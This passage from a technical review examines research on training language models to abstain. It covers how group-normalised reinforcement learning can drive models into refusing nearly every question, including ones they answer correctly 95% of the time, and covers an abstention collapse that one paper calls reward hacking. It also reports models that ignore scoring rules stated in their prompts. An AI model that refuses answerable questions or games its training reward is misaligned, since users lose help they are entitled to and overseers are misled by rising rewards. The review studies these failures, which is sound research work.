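| Mohamadi and colleagues | MATH | not reported | no | gradual |
| Jha and colleagues | medical, multiple choice | about 7% | yes | gradual or steep, depending on the model |
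| Jha and colleagues | MATH, without preparation | 0.03% | yes | no abstention at the reward reported |
| Wei and colleagues | facts, with documents | 8% | yes | gradual |
| Zhang and colleagues | facts, from memory | not reported | yes | a jump, then almost none |

The effect of the reward depends on the starting model, on medical questions as well as on MATH. For the medical questions, Jha and colleagues prepared Granite in two ways, then trained both versions on the same questions with the same rewards. When a random 30% of the answers in the preparatory examples were "I don't know", abstention rose from 3% to 73% as the reward for abstaining went from −0.5 to 0. When the examples used "I don't know" only where Granite had been wrong, abstention stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward.

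The standard deviation column refers to the last step in GRPO's advantage calculation, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this step. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and one abstention. The abstention earns 0.1 more than a wrong answer if its reward is −0.9, and 1 more if its reward is 0, but after the division its advantage is 2 in both cases. If its reward is −1, all five rewards are equal and its advantage is 0. With the division, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 therefore creates the full incentive to abstain on questions where every attempted answer is wrong.

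Groups with correct answers push the other way. The next table gives the chance of being correct at which the two pushes cancel, for groups of five responses, the size Zhang and colleagues used. The calculation treats the attempts as independent and leaves out other parts of the algorithm, such as its limits on update size.

| Reward for abstaining | Exact threshold | Break-even with one abstention in five | Break-even with four abstentions in five |
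|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Without the division, the break-even chance equals the exact threshold in every group. With the division, training pushes a model that already abstains often on a question towards a threshold of 0.5, whatever the reward. This fits the jump at −0.9, the clustering after it, and the six models that kept giving answers too inaccurate for a reward of 0.5.

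The division can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues and Jha and colleagues also used it and saw larger responses to changes in the reward. Their tasks probably produced fewer groups in which every attempt failed. When a question has four options, seven random guesses are all wrong only 13% of the time, and retrieved documents help a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't. By contrast, a model asked for an obscure fact it has never learned will fail on every attempt. Repeating the sweep by Zhang and colleagues without the division would show how much of the clustering the division causes.

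Error rates on PopQA are evidence against another possible explanation, that the models either know a fact or don't, so there are few questions where their chance of being right is between 0.25 and 0.75. If that were so, coverage would hardly depend on the reward, even for an exact optimiser, but nearly all the answers given would be correct. The models trained with a reward of 0.5 got 29% to 39% of their PopQA answers wrong.

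### Training on the whole curve

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RLSR, a method that doesn't require choosing a reward for abstaining. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the training reward targets the area under the risk-coverage curve. The user sets a confidence threshold after training, so one training run gives the whole curve.

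The algorithm pools 1,536 responses, 32 to each of 48 questions, and ranks them by stated confidence. A response's rank sets the size of its reward, which is positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. If a share β of the responses rank lower, the size is about −ln(1 − β), which is 0.7 for a response in the middle and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. AURC gives errors these same weights but gives correct answers no credit, so Luo and colleagues added a matching reward for them.

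This reward does not include r, but it implies a threshold of 0.5. A response with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 times its weight on average, so claiming more confidence always raises the expected reward if p is above 0.5, and claiming less raises it if p is below 0.5. RLCR's squared-error term is instead smallest when the stated confidence equals p. This difference probably contributes to RLSR's poorer calibration, though a user can correct that by using graded answers to choose the threshold.

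Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On test questions of the same kind, AURC was 0.44 with RLSR, 0.51 with RLCR and 0.56 with ordinary accuracy training. At 10% coverage, selective accuracy was 66%, 54% and 46%, respectively. After training on mathematics, the gaps were smaller, with AURCs of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 in the same order. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, raising RLSR's AURC on HotPotQA from 0.44 to 0.46. RLSR has no separate abstention for the division to favour.

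A better area doesn't guarantee useful coverage at a particular accuracy. Luo and colleagues applied the HotPotQA models to medical exam questions and chose thresholds on separate data to reach 75% accuracy. RLSR answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 30 of 38 right (78.9%). RLCR answered 1.4% and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%). These samples are too small to show which method is more accurate. RLSR's threshold was already at the highest confidence the model can output, so a user who wanted safer answers couldn't raise it.

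## Why training can end in refusing everything

The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with an error penalty of λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck at total refusal even when a better policy exists.

### Two forces that fade together

This analysis treats the decision to answer as separate from the answer itself. The model answers a question with probability p and otherwise abstains. If the penalty for an error is λ, an answer that is correct with probability q earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average, which is positive when q is above the usual threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

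Training doesn't change p directly. It changes the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)), and two forces act on v. The reward pushes v up if m is positive and down if m is negative. The other force pulls v back towards its starting value, v₀. It comes from a penalty on differences between the new model's probabilities and the original model's, known as a KL penalty, which developers often add to keep training from changing a model too much. If β is the strength of this penalty, the total push on v is

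p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor p(1 − p) is the rate at which p changes with v. When p is close to 0, even a large change in v hardly affects how often the model answers, so it hardly affects the reward or the penalty. The table shows the two forces, both of which favour answering, for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a starting p of 0.99.

| Answering probability p | p(1 − p) | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model |
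|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| 0.008 | 0.0079 | 0.0058 | 0.00075 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.000015 | 0.000003 |

When a model almost always abstains, its sampled responses usually provide no training signal. If the probability p of answering is 0.001 and the model responds to each question eight times, 99.2% of the groups of eight contain only abstentions. All eight rewards are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

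The KL penalty does little to prevent total refusal. In this example, the penalty for never answering is only 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.05 points per question. It stays small because it is averaged over the new model's outputs, which no longer include the answers the original model would have given. Swapping the two models in the formula would make the penalty grow without limit as p approaches 0. Che and colleagues show that this version would keep the answering probability at a level proportional to β.

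### How hard questions silence easy ones

The formula alone doesn't explain why p would fall on a question that the model usually gets right, since both forces push it up. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse, and prove that within their model it doesn't happen if any one of them is missing:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because average accuracy is below the threshold.
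- The questions share a bounded readout. The model works out every v from the same few parameters, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones has a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action, so a response that abstains gives no information about whether an answer would have been correct.

Suppose λ is 4.5 and four-fifths of the questions are hard. The model would be right on 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.725, so answering everything loses 2.36 points per question. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to lower v for all the questions at once, including the easy ones.

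The best policy answers only the easy questions and earns 0.145 per question. To learn this policy, the model must separate the two kinds of question widely enough for v to be positive on one and negative on the other. With a bounded signal, the time this takes grows exponentially with the required separation. If each question had its own v, the hard questions would not affect the easy ones, and the model would end up close to the usual answering threshold.

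The average reward is misleading while this happens. In the example, it would rise from −2.36 to almost 0, which looks like steady progress, while coverage falls to almost nothing. Che and colleagues prove that, over a long period, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who plots coverage next to reward would see the problem.

### Collapse within ten steps

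Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with λ = 4.5 and so a threshold of 0.82. They built a training set in which 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. After correcting for an automatic grader that marked some correct answers wrong, average accuracy was about 46%, so answering everything would lose about 2 points per question. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers read p exactly.

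They then measured p on 500 other questions that the model could usually answer. The median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer these questions.

A control run used the same questions and the same random choices but ignored the rewards from the hard questions, while keeping their KL penalty. The median p stayed at 1.000 throughout, again in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the learning signal from the reward on a fixed set of questions was exactly 0, compared with 108 in the control. The signal from the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 0.000000001.

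The 7-billion-parameter version abstained more often from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. In its single run, the median p collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. A run of a few hundred steps would have ended before this recovery.

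Mohamadi and colleagues may have seen a shorter version of the same thing when their λ = 10 model almost stopped answering easy puzzles and later recovered. Their λ = 20 run stopped at step 312, so it might have recovered with more training. They had switched off the KL penalty for the puzzles, but the analysis by Che and colleagues suggests that adding the usual kind wouldn't have helped much.

### What group normalisation does to λ

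None of these collapses depended on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Che and colleagues left the division out of their full-model runs. Mohamadi and colleagues also left it out, as did *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* in its inconclusive reinforcement-learning runs. When training includes the division, λ can stop having an effect.

In a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one answer, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and, after the division, an advantage of √7, or about 2.6. A wrong answer has a reward of −λ and an advantage of −√7, whether λ is 1 or 100. Correct and wrong answers therefore count equally, as they would at λ = 1, so training favours answering whenever q is above 0.5. Che and colleagues prove that this happens whenever answers are much rarer than one per group.

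They find that the division changes the speed of training but does not move the threshold when groups are larger and answers are more frequent. In small groups, the division moves the threshold even when most responses are answers. The next table applies their definitions to groups of eight with λ = 4.5, where the threshold should be 0.82.

| Answers among the eight responses | Accuracy above which training favours answering |
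|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, training then discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. If that question had its own v, p would settle at about 0.2, even though each answer loses 1.2 points on average. Che and colleagues show that the group size determines where p settles, which is on the order of one answer per group.

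The same cancellation occurs in groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, derive the advantage of an abstention when correct answers are very rare. If a share u of the responses abstain, it is approximately

√((1 − u)/u)

The reward for abstaining doesn't appear in the formula. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so the result depends on which reward is higher but not by how much.

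This supports the earlier explanation, still an inference, of why changing the reward barely moved coverage in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues. Che and colleagues tested whether λ loses its effect only on a gate with four parameters, trained on a fixed signal from the language model. When answers were rare, the push on the gate was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answering rate at which λ stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted factor of 4.

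Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response has the same reward and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. Replacing these groups makes each training step more effective, but each step needs more responses, and the expected effect of the reward per response is unchanged.

### Why some abstention training works

TruthRL and TIAR both reduced errors without ending in total refusal. Che and colleagues point out that both used λ = 1, so changing the effective penalty to 1 does not affect them. They also suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for answering everything to give a positive average reward. Results from Wei and colleagues fit this explanation, since their model that almost never abstained would have averaged a reward of 0.21 per question on CRAG at λ = 1.

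The results on PopQA are harder to explain this way. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL, the starting model was right on at most 26% of the questions, so answering everything would score much worse than refusing everything at λ = 1. Yet the trained model answered 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Low average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict total refusal.

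One possible reason is that this model could reason before deciding, while the models trained by Che and colleagues had to choose with their first token. Reasoning may separate known facts from unknown ones well enough that the readout is no longer a bottleneck. Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals in free text. Their experiments cover an ordinary language model that uses the same parameters for deciding and answering, but their proofs don't. All their live tests used short factual questions and a single model family, and they built the training mixtures to meet the first condition.

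### UCPO's moving reward

Zeng and colleagues trained models with fixed abstention rewards of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and a reward of 0 for errors, and kept the division by the standard deviation. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention during training at the two higher rewards, while the much stronger Qwen3-8B stayed near 0%.

They call the first outcome reward hacking, but it is close to the behavior that the reward encourages. Before training, Llama was right on an average of 19% of the problems in five test sets. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, always abstaining earns 0.5 per problem, while the model trained with their method would earn about 0.37. The failure in the experiments by Che and colleagues was different, because that model refused questions that it answered correctly about 95% of the time.

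They also object that abstentions get a negative advantage when a group contains many correct answers. By their own derivation, this happens exactly when the share of answers that are correct is above the abstention reward, which is when the model should answer.

The proposed remedy, UCPO, compares correct and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets the advantage of an abstention to a multiple of a correct answer's advantage. The multiple is positive when errors are common and abstentions rare, and negative when the model abstains too much. Without this adjustment, abstention rose to about 80%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama trained with UCPO was right on 61% of its answers, against 58% with a fixed reward of 0.5. Its F1 score was 52, against 26, which means it gave many more correct answers.

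However, UCPO has no fallback reward for a user to set. If we ignore the smoothing it adds for small groups, its formula balances at 22% abstention on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and at 72% on one it gets right 10% of the time. A threshold rule would always answer the first question and, for any r above 0.1, always decline the second.

With UCPO, the model also learns nothing from groups that have no correct answers or no wrong ones. If a model has never learned a fact, all its attempts fail, so UCPO never trains it to abstain on that question. This may be why UCPO did so badly when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA. The model answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong. With TruthRL at an abstention reward of 0, it answered 20% and got 31% of those wrong.

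Zhang and colleagues take the analysis by Che and colleagues to suggest that methods like UCPO and TIAR can't fully solve the collapse. UCPO discourages excessive abstention, so it might prevent a collapse, but it would do little to reverse one because it needs at least two answers in the same group. At p = 0.008, fewer than 1 in 500 groups of eight contain at least two.

### Training a confidence report instead

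Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the threshold is applied only when the system is in use. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the report c equals q, the true chance of being correct. The gradient of the expected score with respect to c is 2(q − c). It has no factor of p(1 − p), so it strongly raises a report that is far too low.

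The correctness reward α is necessary because the squared error alone can favour worse answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. With α = 2, the scores are 1.39 and 1, so an honest attempt scores higher. Che and colleagues prove that α has to be above 1 for the score to rise with accuracy at every level of accuracy. RLCR's reward corresponds to α = 1, which gives a model that is always wrong and reports 0 almost no incentive to start improving.

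The score also has to reward accurate confidence reports below the threshold. When Che and colleagues made the score constant there in a simulation, the learned confidence stuck at 0.7499, just under the threshold of 0.75.

They trained both Qwen models this way with α = 2, on the kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. A simple linear component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn to state it in words. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the reported confidences, so lower is better. The last column gives the Brier score for reporting the model's final accuracy as the confidence on every question.

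| Model | Coverage at the 0.82 threshold | Final accuracy | Final Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three runs | 47% to about 79% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 7B, one run | 42% to 98% | 94% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Coverage rose instead of collapsing, and the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But if accuracy and Brier score refer to the same questions, the trained confidence reports were hardly better than giving the same confidence for every question. Most of the gain would then come from better answers, with little improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. Che and colleagues say the 1.5B runs show only the direction of the effect, because the confidence-reading component limits the result.

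When abstention training doesn't collapse, it can do better than confidence reports, as it did in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison of their models with RLCR's.

Che and colleagues note that other methods also avoid the collapse, as long as the model must answer during training and learns confidence separately. Zhang and colleagues' TAPS is one such method, because it trains for accuracy and fits a probe afterwards. It would be a natural baseline for the confidence report, since it needs no special reward.

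## Stating the payoffs in the prompt

If a model followed payoffs stated in its prompt, users could choose any point on its accuracy-coverage frontier by changing a number, without retraining the model or using a separate confidence score. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in evaluations partly to test whether models can follow it.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Kimi K2. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. These penalties set the answering threshold at 0.50, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99 respectively.

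On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

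GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. As the penalty went from zero to 100, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both increases were far too small, since no model was more than 74% accurate on these questions and, at a penalty of 100, an answer needed a 99% chance of being correct to be better than abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder questions make uncertainty more visible to the models.

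Overconfidence could explain some of this, but not all of it. A model that is wrongly sure of every answer will answer at any penalty. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that at high penalties, models often answered GPQA questions even when their own stated confidence was below the threshold. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, scores improved when the decision to answer was made outside the model, by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold.

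Some tests found a larger response. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. Models can also abstain too much. Moon cites *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of four-option questions at a stated threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

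### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied all three payoffs in *I-CALM*. They asked GPT-5 mini the 14,267 questions in PopQA, stated the payoffs in the prompt and had the model report its confidence. A correct answer earned 1 point. For each combination of abstention reward and error penalty, the table shows coverage and the implied answering threshold.

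| Stated reward for abstaining | Threshold, no error penalty | Coverage | Threshold, error penalty of 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 87.8% | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.4% | 0.7 | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% | 0.9 | 64.8% |

Changing the payoffs shifted the balance between accuracy and coverage. Selective accuracy rose from 50.4% at the highest coverage in the table to 60.0% at the lowest. But coverage depended mostly on whether the prompt offered any reward for abstaining. Introducing a reward of 0.2 lowered coverage by 11 to 16 points, while raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered coverage by only another 3 or 4 points. An error penalty of 1 lowered coverage by 3 to 9 points.

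Some of these results contradict the threshold formula. With a penalty of 1 and no reward for abstaining, the threshold is 0.5, and the model answered 84.8% of the questions. With no penalty and a reward of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2, so the model should have answered more questions, but it answered fewer (76.7%).

Zong and colleagues also multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The coverage figures below are calculated from their error and retention rates, because the coverage they print for the first row is for a different prompt.

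| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 58% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 56% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | above 1 | 43% | 72% |

They conclude that the model is far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the other two payoffs. If a model maximises its expected score, only the threshold should matter. Starting from the payoffs in the first row, raising either the abstention reward to 0.8 or the error penalty to 5 moves the threshold to 0.90, so the two changes should have the same effect. In the last two rows, almost no answer is worth giving, yet the penalty of 100 left coverage unchanged, while the reward of 40 cut it by 26 points. With that reward, the model still answered 43% of the questions, although abstaining earned 40 times as many points as a correct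 answer.

GPT-5 mini may be comparing the reward for a correct answer with the reward for abstaining, without properly weighing the chance of an error and its penalty. This would explain why a penalty of 100 had no more effect than a penalty of 1. It also fits a test in which Zong and colleagues multiplied all three payoffs by 100. Abstaining again earned 40, but a correct answer now earned 100, and coverage stayed at 68%. A reward of any size for "I don't know" may also act as permission to say it. Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning effort, so it might weigh the payoffs better with more reasoning.

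Their full method also adds five principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the principles lowered coverage from 69% to 56% and raised selective accuracy from 58% to 64.5%. The model's total score rose from 3,383 to 4,823 points, but abstaining on every question would have earned 5,707.

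Zong and colleagues compared this method with a threshold on the model's stated confidence at the same coverage. The threshold gave higher selective accuracy for GPT-5 mini (67.7% against 64.5%), and the prompt gave higher selective accuracy for Llama 3 8B (48.5% against 42.9%). The two were about equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from March 2026. Gemini and Llama improved most when the prompt added the principles, which Zong and colleagues take as a sign that both models respond weakly to payoffs.

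### Permission to abstain and the stated number

Stating payoffs in the prompt may make a model abstain more often just because the prompt mentions abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and stated penalties of 0.5, 1 or 2 points. According to Moon, an explicit instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

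Moon separated the two effects. All the prompts stated the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with credit for abstaining equal to the threshold, and half also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each version from a different stage of training. The table shows abstention rates on 500 factual questions for these models and three larger ones.

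| Model | Rule only, at thresholds 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | Rule plus "I abstain" line, at the same thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% / 67% / 66% | 79% / 80% / 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

Adding one line to the prompt raised abstention by about 70 percentage points in the main test, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Even without a scoring rule, the same line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. A researcher who tests only one threshold could easily mistake this effect for the model following the scoring rule.

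A model that thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be correct would also abstain at every threshold. But Moon found that, with the rule alone, the 12 versions declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which no fixed set of beliefs could justify. This inconsistency affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the worst version.

Moon then showed each model its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain, so the model no longer had to estimate its own chances. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but the table shows that this hardly affected its decisions on real questions. Following a threshold therefore seems to require at least two skills, estimating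 the probability and comparing it with the threshold, and a model can have one without combining it with the other.

Applying the threshold outside the model avoids the second problem. Moon built a calibrated filter from the 12 versions' judgments of their own answers, much like the one Terven and colleagues tested. Coverage was 46%, 17% and 4% at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At 0.5, the average reward was clearly higher than with the "I abstain" line, but at 0.75 it was about the same. When Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the filter did worse at 0.75 than either the "I abstain" line or never answering.

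All of Moon's tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to a stated threshold.

### Training one model to follow any payoff

Prompts might work better if training taught the model what the stated number means. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with the single model described earlier, which responded only weakly to the penalty stated in its prompt.

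The cross-penalty scores suggest one reason for the weak response. Using the model trained separately for each of the five penalties would score 0.682 per problem on average, while using the λ = 2 model for all of them would score 0.654. By this estimate, a model that has already found a good compromise would gain only about 0.03 per problem by learning to read the penalty, so training provides little reward for learning it.

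Terven and colleagues tested whether the reward has to follow the stated threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, they trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, stating thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompts. The paper's payoffs, described earlier, are equivalent to subtracting τ for every answer and adding 1 if it is correct. In one version, τ was the stated threshold, while in the control, the stated threshold still varied but τ was always 0.75.

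They then tested the models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which they had not used in training. Coverage was lower at the higher threshold by 2.0 points in the first version and 2.2 points in the control, so rewarding the model according to the stated threshold did not appear to make coverage respond more to it. With their separate answer selector, coverage on the same questions fell by 20 points.

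The first version earned 0.036 more per question than the control, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the control earned more in one of the three training runs. Comparing eight responses at a time instead of four also gave a small gain that could have been due to chance, as did training on each question at all three thresholds instead of one.

Terven and colleagues point out that the stated threshold often drops out of the training signal. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, never abstains, and gets three right. The threshold τ lowers all eight rewards equally, so it cancels in every comparison. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, and a wrong one has −3/7, or −0.43. Training then rewards accuracy but doesn't teach the model when to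 abstain.

If one of the five wrong answers becomes an abstention, τ affects the advantages again. The abstention earns 0 and the other seven responses average 3/7 − τ, so its advantage is τ − 3/7, which is 0.22 when τ is 0.65 and 0.42 when τ is 0.85. Such mixed groups are rare when a model seldom abstains, as with Granite on MATH. Larger groups would include an abstention more often. Terven and colleagues don't claim that the cancellation explains their inconclusive results.

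Training on worked examples avoids this problem because the examples can show when to abstain at each threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, which included an answer only when the model's recalibrated confidence was high enough. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, behaved much more sensibly. It answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never answered a question that it had declined at a lower threshold. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training examples, it scored higher than it would have by never answering. This is the best evidence so far that one model can learn to follow a stated threshold, but it comes from a single training run.

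The learned behaviour was also fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, coverage jumped to 93%. Anyone relying on a model trained to respond to stated payoffs would need to retest it after even a small change to the prompt.
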